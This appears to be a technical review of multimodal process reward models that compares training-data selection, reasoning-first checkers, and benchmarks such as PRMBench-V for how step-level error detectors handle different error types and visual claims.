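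Many multimodal PRMs learn from VisualPRM400K, a public dataset whose later version contains 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million automatically labelled steps. Only 3.57% of those steps are labelled "wrong", compared with 31.7% in VisualProcessBench. With so few examples of errors, training on this data does little to teach a PRM to flag them.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, looked for a smaller and more useful selection. They gave each solution a score:

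(p × (1 − p) + 0.05) × R

Here p is the share of steps labelled correct. R is the average rate at which a solver reaches the right answer when it continues from those steps, so it indicates how far the "correct" labels can be trusted. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when half the steps are correct and half are wrong. Take three solutions with six steps each:

| Steps labelled correct | R | Score |
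|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The second solution is the best choice because it contains clear errors alongside steps that are probably sound. The third also has a mixture, but its steps labeled correct almost never lead to the right answer, and many of those labels may be wrong.

With InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, training on the best tenth of the data gave 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random tenth and 65.1 for the whole dataset. The untrained model scored 52.3 in this set-up. (The paper calls its overall measure micro F1, but the values match a weighted average of the macro F1 scores for the five sources, so they are probably comparable with the earlier ones.)

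Single comparisons of this kind are noisy. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a random 15% of the data gave 59.8 while a random 10% gave 62.0, although more data should not hurt. The better evidence is that the selected data did better than random data of the same size in all twelve comparisons, which covered two base models and six sizes.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps. With a quarter of the data, random selection gave 63.4, giving priority to these mixed solutions gave 64.7, and the full formula gave 65.5. Choosing only by R gave 62.8, worse than random.

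### Writing an analysis before the verdict

VisualPRM scores each step without writing anything first. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to reason in words before it judges. VRPRM first reads the picture, the question and the entire solution, and writes one short analysis. It then outputs 1 or 0 for each step in turn, with the analysis and its earlier verdicts still in its context. A revised version of the paper compares VRPRM with checkers from 2026.

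Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in two stages. In the first, the model learned from 1,378 solutions with analyses written by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts agreed with the automatic labels they considered most reliable. Kimi's analyses passed this filter for 82.8% of the solutions in which every step was correct, but only 46.8% of those with a wrong step. The filter removes bad training examples, but it may also remove the solutions whose errors are hardest to recognise.

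The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 other solutions. The model judged each solution 16 times, and verdicts that agreed with the automatic labels received a higher reward. Nearly all of the reward depended on macro F1 within the solution, so approving every step earned a low reward whenever a solution contained errors. Chen and colleagues also raised the share of wrong steps to 35% in the first stage and 32% in the second, close to the share in VisualProcessBench.

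| Version | With analysis | Without analysis |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 66.8 | 61.6 |
| After both stages | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The untrained model scored 42.5 with the same procedure, barely more than a checker that approves every step. A model evidently needs more than the ability to reason at length to be a good checker.

Writing the analysis added 5.1 points after the first stage and 3.7 after the second. It also slowed checking from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds per solution. Both versions receive the whole solution before giving a verdict, so access to the later steps can't explain the gain in points. But the version without the analysis gives all its verdicts in a single list, and this difference in format may account for some of the gain.

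VRPRM's 7-point lead over VisualPRM is a less useful comparison because VRPRM has a newer base model and more balanced training data, and because VisualPRM receives only the steps up to the one it is judging. Without its analysis, VRPRM scored 65.5, the same as InternVL2.5-8B trained on the selected tenth of the data.

It is also uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributed. Chen and colleagues gave the first-stage model ordinary supervised training on the same pool of 40,000 solutions, and its score fell from 66.8 to 61.2. They credit the 8-point gap to reinforcement learning. But the supervised training used examples without written analyses, and 61.2 is very close to what the first-stage model scored without an analysis, so the extra training may have taught the model to stop making good use of its reasoning.

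VRPRM's training instructions tell it to reject a step that depends on an uncorrected error. If it follows them, it will reject the addition 54 + 32 = 86, which the annotators approved.

### Other changes and their gains

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called EVPV-PRM, which compares the solver's claims about the picture with facts that another model extracts from it. The checker scored 67.5 with those facts and 62.1 without them.

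*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents BetaPRM, a PRM that predicts the chance of success from each step and how far to trust that prediction. On four base models it scored between 61.0 and 62.9, which ranged from 0.6 points below to 1.2 points above ordinary PRMs on the same base models. The researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest F1 for each model, so these scores are somewhat optimistic if they tuned it on the test data. BetaPRM is mainly meant to help choose between solutions, so they describe the result as preserving the ability to detect errors.

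The comparison also did not use the strongest ordinary PRMs available. Its ordinary PRMs learned to predict the exact share of continuations that reached the right answer. The one built on InternVL2.5-8B scored 61.5, while *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports 65.1 for the same base model and dataset with yes-or-no labels. This small change in how the model used its training labels made more difference than the estimate of reliability.

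In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* introduced BayesianPRM, which combines 20 predictions for each step and gives more weight to the cautious ones. It scored 62.2, 2.4 points above an ordinary PRM but well below VRPRM.

| Checker | Main change | Macro F1 | Without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, selected 10% of the data | Solutions with a mixture of correct and wrong steps | 65.5 | 62.9 |
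| EVPV-PRM | Compares claims with extracted facts about the picture | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| BetaPRM on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Estimates its own reliability | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| BayesianPRM | Combines several cautious predictions | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| VRPRM | Writes an analysis first | 69.2 | 65.5 |

These gains can't just be added together, because the base models differ and some of the changes may fix the same mistakes. VRPRM's 69.2 is the highest score in these papers. If we assume, as before, that a checker flags as many steps as there are wrong ones, this score corresponds to finding about 58% of the wrong steps and rejecting about 20% of the correct ones. *VisualPRM* reports no score for people on the same task, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the checkers' mistakes and how much from debatable labels.

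### Newer general-purpose models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, has the highest score of any general-purpose model in these papers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it scored 67.1 from a prompt alone, well above VisualPRM and close to the best specially trained checkers. With EVPV-PRM's check of claims about the picture added, it scored 68.6. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision scored 62.8 from a prompt alone. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 58.5, less than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored in the original test, so newer general-purpose models are not always better checkers.

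The prompts may explain part of that last result. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 in the original tests and 53.6 in those by Wang and colleagues, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 and 57.2. Differences of three or four points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one prompted model is better than another. When Chen and colleagues reran VisualPRM with its official code and cut-off, its score rose only from 62.0 to 62.2.

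The latest of these papers dates from October 2026, but none gives a VisualProcessBench score for a general-purpose model released that year, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on ProcessBench, but it had reference solutions to help it. Checkers on VisualProcessBench don't get reference solutions, and they also have to read the diagram.

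## Which kinds of error do checkers miss?

A score on VisualProcessBench doesn't show which kinds of error a checker misses. A checker that overlooks false theorems and one that misreads diagrams could both score 62. Natural errors also make the kinds hard to compare, because some are rare and each kind turns up on different problems. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore inserts nine kinds of error into solutions to the same problems. Its benchmark, PRMBench-V, has 907 questions with pictures and one flawed solution per question for each kind of error, 8,163 solutions in all. Earlier multimodal tests, such as MPBench and the 2,400-case ProJudge (2025), do not cover all their error types for every question. About two-thirds of the questions in PRMBench-V are mathematics, including geometry, and the rest are biology,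 chemistry and physics.

### Nine kinds of inserted error

Eight of the nine kinds come from PRMBench, the earlier benchmark without pictures. The examples below apply the definitions to the problem with parallel lines AB and CD, where the correct solution finds that angle CED is 74°, angle C is 32°, and angle B equals angle C.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The solution doesn't need the step | "Angle DEB is 106°." |
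| Circular logic | The reasoning returns to an earlier step | "Angle B is 32°, so angle C is 32°," after the solver has derived B from C |
| False statement | The step contradicts an established fact | "The angles of a triangle add up to 190°." |
| Contradiction | The step conflicts with another step | "Angle CED is 64°," after step 1 gave 74° |
| Misapplied rule | The rule holds elsewhere but not here | "By Pythagoras's theorem, CD² + CE² = DE²," although angle C is not a right angle |
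| Overconfidence | The step asserts something false with unjustified certainty | "Triangle CDE is undoubtedly equilateral." |
| Missing prerequisite | The step leaves out a condition that the argument needs | "Angle B equals angle C," with no mention of parallel lines |
| Deceptive step | The step looks like a correct one but has a subtle change | "CD = CE, so angle C equals angle D." |
| Visual misreading | The step describes the picture wrongly | "A and D are on the same side of BC." |

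Visual misreading is the new kind of error in PRMBench-V. It replaces a PRMBench category of correct alternative solutions, so every solution in PRMBench-V contains an error. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often checkers reject correct solutions.

The kinds of error overlap. Song and colleagues, who defined the original eight, treat misapplied rules and overconfident errors as special cases of false statements, and circular logic as a special case of redundancy. The table's example of a deceptive step is also a false statement. Checkers often confuse the kinds too. When Chan and colleagues asked 11 models to name the kind of error, the best, Gemma 3 27B, was right in 39% of cases. No model recognised more than 18% of the deceptive steps as deceptive.

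Chan and colleagues describe circular logic as a step that relies on a later step, which in turn depends on the first, so that the solution assumes what it sets out to prove. But in their instructions to checkers, they describe it as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step, and their worked example just repeats earlier conclusions. A checker may therefore be able to find many of these errors by looking for repetition.

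### Making an item

GPT-4o solves the question step by step. The researchers then remove the last step and the answer, and give the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o itself. They keep the solution only if all three models reach the right answer from it, although a model can sometimes do so despite a wrong step.

Next, GPT-4o receives the question, the picture, the correct answer, the solution and a description of one kind of error. It must change or add steps so that the solution looks plausible but is wrong, and adjust the later steps to follow from the mistake. Finally, it lists the steps it has changed and specifies which are errors.

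Suppose the inserted error is the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to 190°. Angle C then becomes 190° − 74° − 74° = 42°, and so does angle B. The claim about the triangle is clearly wrong. The step "Angle B equals angle C, so it is 42°" is harder to classify, because the reasoning is sound but the number is wrong. GPT-4o classifies such steps when it lists the errors, and a checker has to classify them the same way to get full marks.

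Human reviewers then check that the original solution was sound and that the new error is of the intended kind and fits into the reasoning, and they discard items that fail. Two researchers independently judged 100 of the remaining items on whether the reasoning was really wrong and whether the error belonged to its assigned kind. They agreed on 94, but this agreement rate doesn't measure how often GPT-4o listed exactly the right steps.

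Some inserted errors are also easy to spot from their wording. In one published item, the task is to find part of a 98° arc on a circle. Step 6, one of the inserted errors, begins with "An incorrect assumption" and later calls its own equation "mistakenly staged". A checker could flag this step without doing any geometry.

### Strict accuracy

In the circle problem, the errors are in steps 4, 5 and 6. PRMBench-V scores a checker's answer in three ways:

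| Steps flagged | Precision | Recall | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

If a solution has three wrong steps and a checker flags only two of them, steps 4 and 5, its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. Its strict accuracy is 0 because it would have to flag every wrong step and no others to score on that measure. Chan and colleagues call precision and recall the "relaxed" measures. They calculate all three measures for each solution and then average them across solutions, so a solution with many errors counts no more than one with a single error.

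Step 7 is labeled "correct" even though it repeats the result of step 6, so flagging it as well would be an easy mistake.

Chan and colleagues defend the strict measure by arguing that missing even one error may invalidate the whole chain of reasoning. But a checker that flags only step 4 has found enough to reject the solution. Strict accuracy matters more when a developer uses the verdict on each step as a training reward or wants to show a student exactly what went wrong.

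Strict accuracy also falls quickly as the number of wrong steps grows. Suppose a checker never flags a correct step and has an independent 80% chance of flagging each wrong one. Its strict accuracy would be 0.80 on solutions with one wrong step, but only 0.51 on solutions with three. This matters when comparing kinds of error, because some affect more steps than others. In PRMBench, where GPT-4o also inserted the errors, solutions with a false statement have 2.8 wrong steps on average and those with a contradiction have 1.6.

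### Results by kind

Chan and colleagues tested 14 prompted models and two PRMs, URSA-RM-8B and MM-PRM. These models date from 2024 and 2025, although PRMBench-V appeared in 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall strict accuracy, 0.34. The table gives Gemini's results and the average for all 14 prompted models, calculated from the published scores.

| Kind | Prompted models, average strict accuracy | Gemini 1.5 Pro, strict accuracy | Gemini 1.5 Pro, precision | Gemini 1.5 Pro, recall | URSA-RM-8B, strict accuracy | MM-PRM, strict accuracy |
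|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplied rule | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Circular logic | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Contradiction | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Redundancy | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Visual misreading | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Overconfidence | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Deceptive step | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
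| Missing prerequisite | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| False statement | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Misapplied rules and circular logic are the easiest kinds for prompted models to detect. The six lowest-scoring kinds have similar scores, so their exact order means little. False statements have the lowest average in Chan and colleagues' table, and only one prompted model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above 0.20 on them. Chan and colleagues nevertheless describe false statements as moderately difficult, with leading models typically scoring between 0.20 and 0.40, and emphasise the weak results on missing prerequisites and deceptive steps.

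The models could score this low and still catch part of an error, as Gemini 1.5 Pro often did. When it flagged a step in a solution with a false statement, it was usually right, but it found 58% of the wrong steps. The rewritten later steps are a likely reason, since a checker may notice the false claim about the triangle but approve the 42° that follows from it. Chan and colleagues also saw models find the error and then flag correct steps after it. But precision is well above recall for these kinds of error, which suggests that the models more often stopped too early.

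Visual misreadings also seem easier to recognize than to trace to the steps they spoil. When InternVL3-78B had to name the kind of error, it correctly named a visual misreading in 67% of the relevant cases, but it marked exactly the right steps in only 18%. According to *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, PRMs trained without labels for steps in which the solver reads the picture tend to approve all such steps.

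A missing prerequisite is difficult for a different reason, because the solution may not contain a false sentence. "Angle B equals angle C" is true whether or not the solver mentions the parallel lines, so the checker has to detect the omission. Results from PRMBench also suggest that missing prerequisites are difficult. Its four proprietary models averaged 61.6 on them and 72.4 on false statements. False statements were among the easier errors in that test, although they are the hardest in PRMBench-V. PRMBench's score gives credit for each correct verdict, which may explain much of the difference.

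For the two PRMs, Chan and colleagues flagged the lowest-scoring steps in each solution, up to the true number of wrong steps, which no developer would know in practice. With that number known, choosing steps at random in a nine-step solution would succeed 11% of the time if there were one error and less than 3% of the time if there were two. The PRMs' overall strict accuracies of 0.16 and 0.14 are therefore poor, though probably better than chance.

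MM-PRM's scores range from 0.02 to 0.29 across the kinds of error, although Chan and colleagues call the PRMs' results relatively balanced. The PRMs' strengths are almost the reverse of the prompted models'. They matched or beat every prompted model on false statements and overconfident errors, perhaps partly because they were given the number of steps to flag. On misapplied rules, URSA-RM-8B found 10% of the wrong steps and MM-PRM 13%, no better than picking steps at random. PRMs as a class don't seem to have this weakness, since the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored nearly as well on misapplied rules (72.2) as on false statements (73.7) in PRMBench.

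A checker can be reliable on one kind of error and unreliable on another, so Chan and colleagues also propose BR2-PRM, a method that accounts for this when a checker chooses between solutions.

### Telling the checker what to look for

The prompted models were helped in a different way, by instructions that described the kind of error in the solution. A model checking a solution with a redundant step, for example, was told to look for redundancy. Someone checking a new solution can't provide that information.

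Chan and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models after removing the description. The models now had to name the kind of error and explain it as well as list the wrong steps. These are the average strict accuracies, again calculated from the published scores:

| Kind | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied rule | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Circular logic | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Contradiction | 0.22 | 0.30 |
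| Redundancy | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Visual misreading | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Deceptive step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missing prerequisite | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| False statement | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Without the hint, redundancy had the lowest scores of any kind of error. InternVL3-78B's score fell from 0.26 to 0.05 on redundancy and from 0.69 to 0.39 on misapplied rules, so the high scores for misapplied rules in the main test depended partly on the hint. The hint made little difference for most other kinds of error, presumably because a checker looks for false statements anyway.

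Oddly, the models found contradictions more easily without a description. Much of the gain came from weaker models, such as InternVL2.5-8B, whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.31. Chan and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble using the descriptions. The new instructions also required the models to explain what was wrong, which may itself have helped them find the contradictions. Because the experiment removed the description and added this requirement at the same time, it can't separate the two explanations.

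### Is an unnecessary step an error?

A checker that approves "The angles of a triangle add up to 190°" has made a mistake. Approving "Angle DEB is 106°", which is true but unnecessary, is less clearly a mistake.

Song and colleagues accept that redundant steps do not affect correctness, but include them in PRMBench because they take computing time and make a solution harder to follow. They collect two scores per step from each checker, one for validity and one for redundancy. Ruan and colleagues also test redundancy as a separate task. VisualProcessBench leaves steps that add no information out of the score. PRMBench-V includes redundancy and false statements in the same overall average, and the PRMs it tests return only one score per step. A PRM that has learned to judge correctness should give a true but unnecessary step a high score, so URSA-RM-8B's 0.05 on redundancy is weak evidence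 that it judges correctness badly.

Leaving out redundancy would barely change the overall results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average would rise from 0.34 to 0.35 and URSA-RM-8B's from 0.16 to 0.18.

Whether a step is unnecessary also depends on what the solution is for. A solver might finish by checking that the angles of triangle CDE add up to 180° (32° + 74° + 74°). A proof doesn't need that step, but a teacher might want it. GPT-4o wrote the original solutions for PRMBench-V and was instructed to show how it verified its work in the final step. Some solutions probably contain deliberate redundancy that isn't labeled as an error, and a checker that flags it loses precision. This could be one reason Gemini 1.5 Pro's precision was lowest on redundancy, at 0.62.

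The boundary can be just as unclear in items that are supposed to contain false statements. One example in PRMBench asks for a product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8). The solver reduces it to a product of sines, and GPT-4o then inserts a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. Step 9 states the formula correctly:

sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2)

The formula doesn't help solve this problem, and the detour contains a real mistake three steps later. But the labels mark the whole detour as wrong, including step 9, whose statement is true. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost credit for approving that step.

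*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses an even wider definition of a process error. It includes visual misreadings, logical fallacies, and "incidental mistakes" that leave the answer unchanged, such as spelling slips and inconsistent units. It is reasonable to expect a checker to find all of these, but an average score across them mixes correctness with presentation. Separate scores are more useful, especially to a developer who wants to reward correct steps without rewarding short ones.

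### Errors sorted by cause or by structure

Other tests classify errors differently. *MMErroR* (2026) sorts them by whether the solver misread the picture, misused knowledge, misunderstood the question or reasoned badly. It counts a missing premise as bad reasoning, whereas PRMBench-V gives it a category of its own. PRMBench-V has no category for misunderstanding the question. If a solver correctly worked out angle CED but gave it as the answer to a question about angle B, none of its nine categories would describe the mistake very well.

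*MAMath-Bench* mainly covers errors in the structure of a solution. Of its 203 flawed solutions, 83 contain a wrong calculation. The other 120 have structural errors, with 30 of each type: a redundant step, a repeated step, a missing step, or two steps in the wrong order. For example, if two steps were swapped in the angle problem, the solver would use the size of angle CED to calculate angle C before showing that angle CED is 74°.

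The tested systems include GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other models newer than those in PRMBench-V, along with groups of models that work together. As in the main test of PRMBench-V, the instructions name the kind of flaw. Several systems found nearly all the wrong calculations and repeated steps. Even the strongest systems were only moderately accurate on missing steps. No system found more than about 33% of the redundant steps, and many found around 10%. Most scored close to zero on swapped steps, where Qwen3-VL-32B did best. Each category has 30 solutions, so 33% is ten solutions and 10% is three, and small differences between systems are not meaningful.

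These results agree with PRMBench-V that repetition is easy to find and redundancy is hard, and they suggest that newer models still have trouble with redundancy. A checker can find a repeated step by matching it to earlier text, but recognising a redundant step requires working out whether anything later depends on it.

False steps are among the easiest flaws to catch in *MAMath-Bench* and among the hardest in PRMBench-V, probably because the researchers inserted them differently. *MAMath-Bench* changes a calculation and leaves the surrounding steps alone. A solution might say that angle C is 42° and then that angle B, which equals it, is 32°, so the checker can find the error by noticing the mismatch. The checker also has to name only the first wrong step. In PRMBench-V the later steps follow from the mistake, so there may be no mismatch to notice, and the checker has to find every step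 that the labels count as wrong. Natural errors often affect later steps too, because a solver that has calculated 42° will normally go on to use it. High scores on isolated wrong calculations are therefore a poor guide to how well a checker would catch natural errors.

Swapped steps are the extreme case of a flaw that no single sentence reveals, because every statement can still be true. A checker that judges each statement separately will then approve them all. To catch the swap, it has to track which results depend on which, and it gets credit only if it names both steps. Some readers might accept the order if the missing justification comes a line later. *MAMath-Bench* also doesn't specify how many of its flawed solutions belong to problems with pictures, so its results may mostly reflect how well checkers follow an argument in text.

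## Do checkers compare the steps with the picture?

Some wrong steps look wrong only to someone who can see the diagram. Wang and colleagues, who developed EVPV-PRM, give an example from VisualProcessBench. The problem gives the graph of a function and asks where the function is continuous but not differentiable. The graph has a sharp corner at x = 1, so the answer is 1. The solver defines both terms correctly, but then writes that the sharp corner is at x = −2, concludes that the answer is −2, and claims to verify this in a final step.

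The conclusion would be right if the graph did have a corner at −2. This false premise about the picture is the solution's only error. Because the text is consistent and its deductions are valid, a checker that relies on the text will approve the whole solution.

### Calculations and visual relations

VisualPRM is much better at spotting a wrong calculation than a wrong description of the picture. Gui, Chen and Zhang tested this in *RelPRM* (2026) on 100 questions from VisualProcessBench. For each question, they chose one calculation step and one step that describes a relation in the picture, and wrote a correct and a wrong version of each. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher in 95% of the calculation pairs but only 64% of the relation pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

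In one triangle problem, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 20 cos 60° = 11 lowered VisualPRM's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Another step correctly described a side as adjacent to the marked angle, and changing "adjacent" to "opposite" raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963.

Gui and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels in VisualPRM's training data. These labels can mark a false step as correct if the solver never uses that step, even when it gets something like the direction of an arrow wrong.

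Misreadings are also common. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench into five causes: misreading the picture, faulty logic, wrong calculation, lack of knowledge and incompleteness. Misreading the picture was the largest group. Gemini could further label a misreading as a misread value, a misunderstood structure or a misidentified object.

People reviewed only some of Gemini's classifications, and Gemini can misread diagrams too. The count also depends on whether it includes later errors caused by a misreading. In the graph problem, annotators marked the false claim and the three steps after it as wrong, so a single misreading could count four times.

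### A separate reading of the picture

Wang and colleagues' method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), makes the comparison with the picture a separate task. It works like this:

1. The solver writes its solution and notes, for each step, which visible fact the step depends on, if any. In the graph problem, this would be "the graph has a sharp corner at x = −2".
2. A second model reads the picture and the question, without seeing the solution, and lists facts such as lengths, parallel lines and how the parts of a figure fit together. It gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1.
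3. A fixed procedure compares the solver's claims with the list and gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. A claim about a number gets 0 if the listed value is too different.
4. The geometric mean of these scores is the solution's reliability, r. A single score near 0 pulls it down sharply.
5. A verifier scores each step from −1 to 1. If the step depends on the picture, EVPV multiplies its score by 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))). This factor is close to 1 when r is high and close to 0 when r is low.

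Suppose the corner at −2 is the solver's only visual claim, and the second model lists a corner at 1 instead. Then r is almost 0 and the factor is about 0.007, which reduces that step's score from 0.8 to 0.005.

The matching is fairly crude. Numbers can differ by up to 15%, so a solver that misreads 74° as 84° still gets credit. Relations match according to the words they share. In the problem with the parallel lines AB and CD, the false claim "AB is parallel to DE" and the true fact "AB is parallel to CD" have one of their three segment names in common, so the false claim scores a third of the fact's confidence instead of 0. The claim that A and D lie on opposite sides of BC doesn't fit any of the relation types, so it would probably get the neutral score of 0.5.

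Multiplying by a positive factor also can't turn an approval into a rejection. On VisualProcessBench, any score above 0 counts as approval, so 0.005 has the same effect as 0.8. The factor weakens rejections too. If the verifier scores the false claim −0.9, EVPV moves that score to almost 0, which makes the solution look better when a developer combines the step scores to choose between solutions. Because r applies to the whole solution, one misreading also weakens the scores of other steps that describe the picture correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest estimating reliability for each step.

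Any improvement on VisualProcessBench must therefore come from another part of the method. Prompted checkers also receive the list of facts as text, and the experiments below imply that EVPV-PRM's verifier does too. The verifier can then reject a step that puts the corner at −2, because the list puts it at 1. Wang and colleagues report small changes in macro F1, from 66.7 to 67.5, when they move the midpoint of the factor from its usual 0.5, but the published formula can't produce such changes because it never alters a verdict.

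### What the facts and the picture add

The facts helped all six prompted checkers that Wang and colleagues tested, but the gains varied from 0.7 points for GPT-4o-mini to 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B. The larger gain is surprising because the model that lists the facts is much smaller than Qwen3-VL-235B and learned the task from examples that Qwen3-VL-235B wrote. The large model could evidently read many of these facts itself, but it may not have used them when judging a step. However, it had seen correct solutions when it wrote the examples, which would have shown it what to look for.

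For EVPV-PRM, the researchers removed or changed different parts of the input:

| What the verifier receives | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Picture and list of facts | 67.5 |
| Picture and an ordinary caption | 63.4 |
| Picture without the facts | 62.1 |
| Picture and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts without the picture | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

A second version that also kept the picture but removed the facts scored 64.1, so the facts add between three and five points. Their accuracy matters, because scores were lower with shuffled facts than with none. As the researchers randomly changed more of the facts, the score of every checker they tried fell steadily.

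Removing the picture hurt performance more than removing the earlier steps of the solution. Without the earlier steps, EVPV-PRM still scored 63.5. With neither the picture nor the facts, it did no better than random guessing on each step.

The drop probably overstates how much EVPV-PRM relies on the picture. A checker without the picture should still catch wrong calculations and contradictions, which would put it above chance. But EVPV-PRM was trained to judge solutions with a picture, so taking the picture away may disrupt its judgement of everything else. Another result is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers removed so many facts that the list became badly incomplete, the score fell to 35.8, below what a checker would get by approving every step. The verifier may have treated missing facts as evidence against correct claims.

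The list is fairly accurate in normal use. Annotators compared the lists for 534 pictures with the pictures themselves. The pictures supported 82% of the listed facts, and the lists included 92% of the facts needed for a solution. The lists were least accurate on relations such as parallel and perpendicular lines, where about a quarter of the listed facts were wrong. In geometry, such an error could lead the verifier to reject a correct step.

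EVPV also depends on the solver to report when it uses the picture. In a check of 415 solutions, solvers failed to report this for 5.9% of the steps that used the picture. The rate was 10.6% for an 8B solver and 1.2% for a 38B one, so weaker solvers are more likely to leave a misreading out of the comparison.

### Separate verdicts on the picture and the logic

*GM-PRM* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also separates reading the picture from reasoning, but uses one model for both. The checker describes the purpose of a step, judges the step's agreement with the picture and its logic, and then gives an overall verdict. At the first wrong step, it stops and writes a correction, and the solver continues from there.

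For the step "AB is parallel to DE, so angle B equals angle C", the checker should first report that the step disagrees with the picture. This is more useful to a student than a low score. But if the checker misreads the picture in the same way as the solver, it has no independent list of facts it can use to correct the mistake.

The training data has a related weakness. GPT-4o wrote the example verdicts, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with automatic labels. The step about AB and DE would probably be labelled correct, since that takes only one continuation that reaches 32°, so the filter would discard a verdict from GPT-4o that correctly rejected the step. The part of the model that encodes the picture also stayed fixed during training.

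GM-PRM raised the average accuracy of six solvers by 2.9 to 5.9 points on five sets of problems. The gains were largest in plane geometry, which makes up much of GM-PRM's training data. The gains come from correcting steps and choosing among eight solutions as well as from checking the picture. The experiments vary the number of solutions and the aggregation rule but never remove the separate verdict on the picture, so they don't show how much that verdict helps.

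### Changing the picture

A more direct test is to keep the solution the same and change the picture. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) does this with nine checkers, including VisualPRM. The researchers inserted a false claim about the picture into a correct solution, then edited the picture to make the claim true. For example, if a chart shows a bar at 40 and the false claim puts it at 60, the edit raises the bar to 60. A checker that compares the solution with the picture should then change its verdict.

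Some checkers change their verdicts even when nothing important has changed, so Khanbayov and Kurban subtract from each checker's score the share of verdicts that change when they re-encode the picture without altering its content. A checker that ignores the picture scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

They also gave each checker the original picture with both the correct solution and the solution containing the false claim, and measured how often it scored the correct solution higher. A checker that ignored the picture would get at most about 0.5 on this second test, since ties count as failures.

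| Checker | Verdict follows the edit | Correct solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Most of these checkers clearly use the picture, though far from reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, did best on both tests.

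A low score in the first column doesn't prove that a checker ignores the picture, because the checker may have missed the edit. Llama-3.2-Vision never changed its verdict on 22 science questions, yet it preferred the correct solution every time the picture was unedited. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that, on the two larger sets of questions, the typical checker changed its verdict for only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

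Researchers disagree about whether the checker fails to detect the change or detects it but relies more on the text. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) studies a similar problem in solvers by swapping the picture partway through a solution and prompting the solver to look again. Sometimes the checker cannot detect the difference at all. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but become identical when software resizes them for the model.

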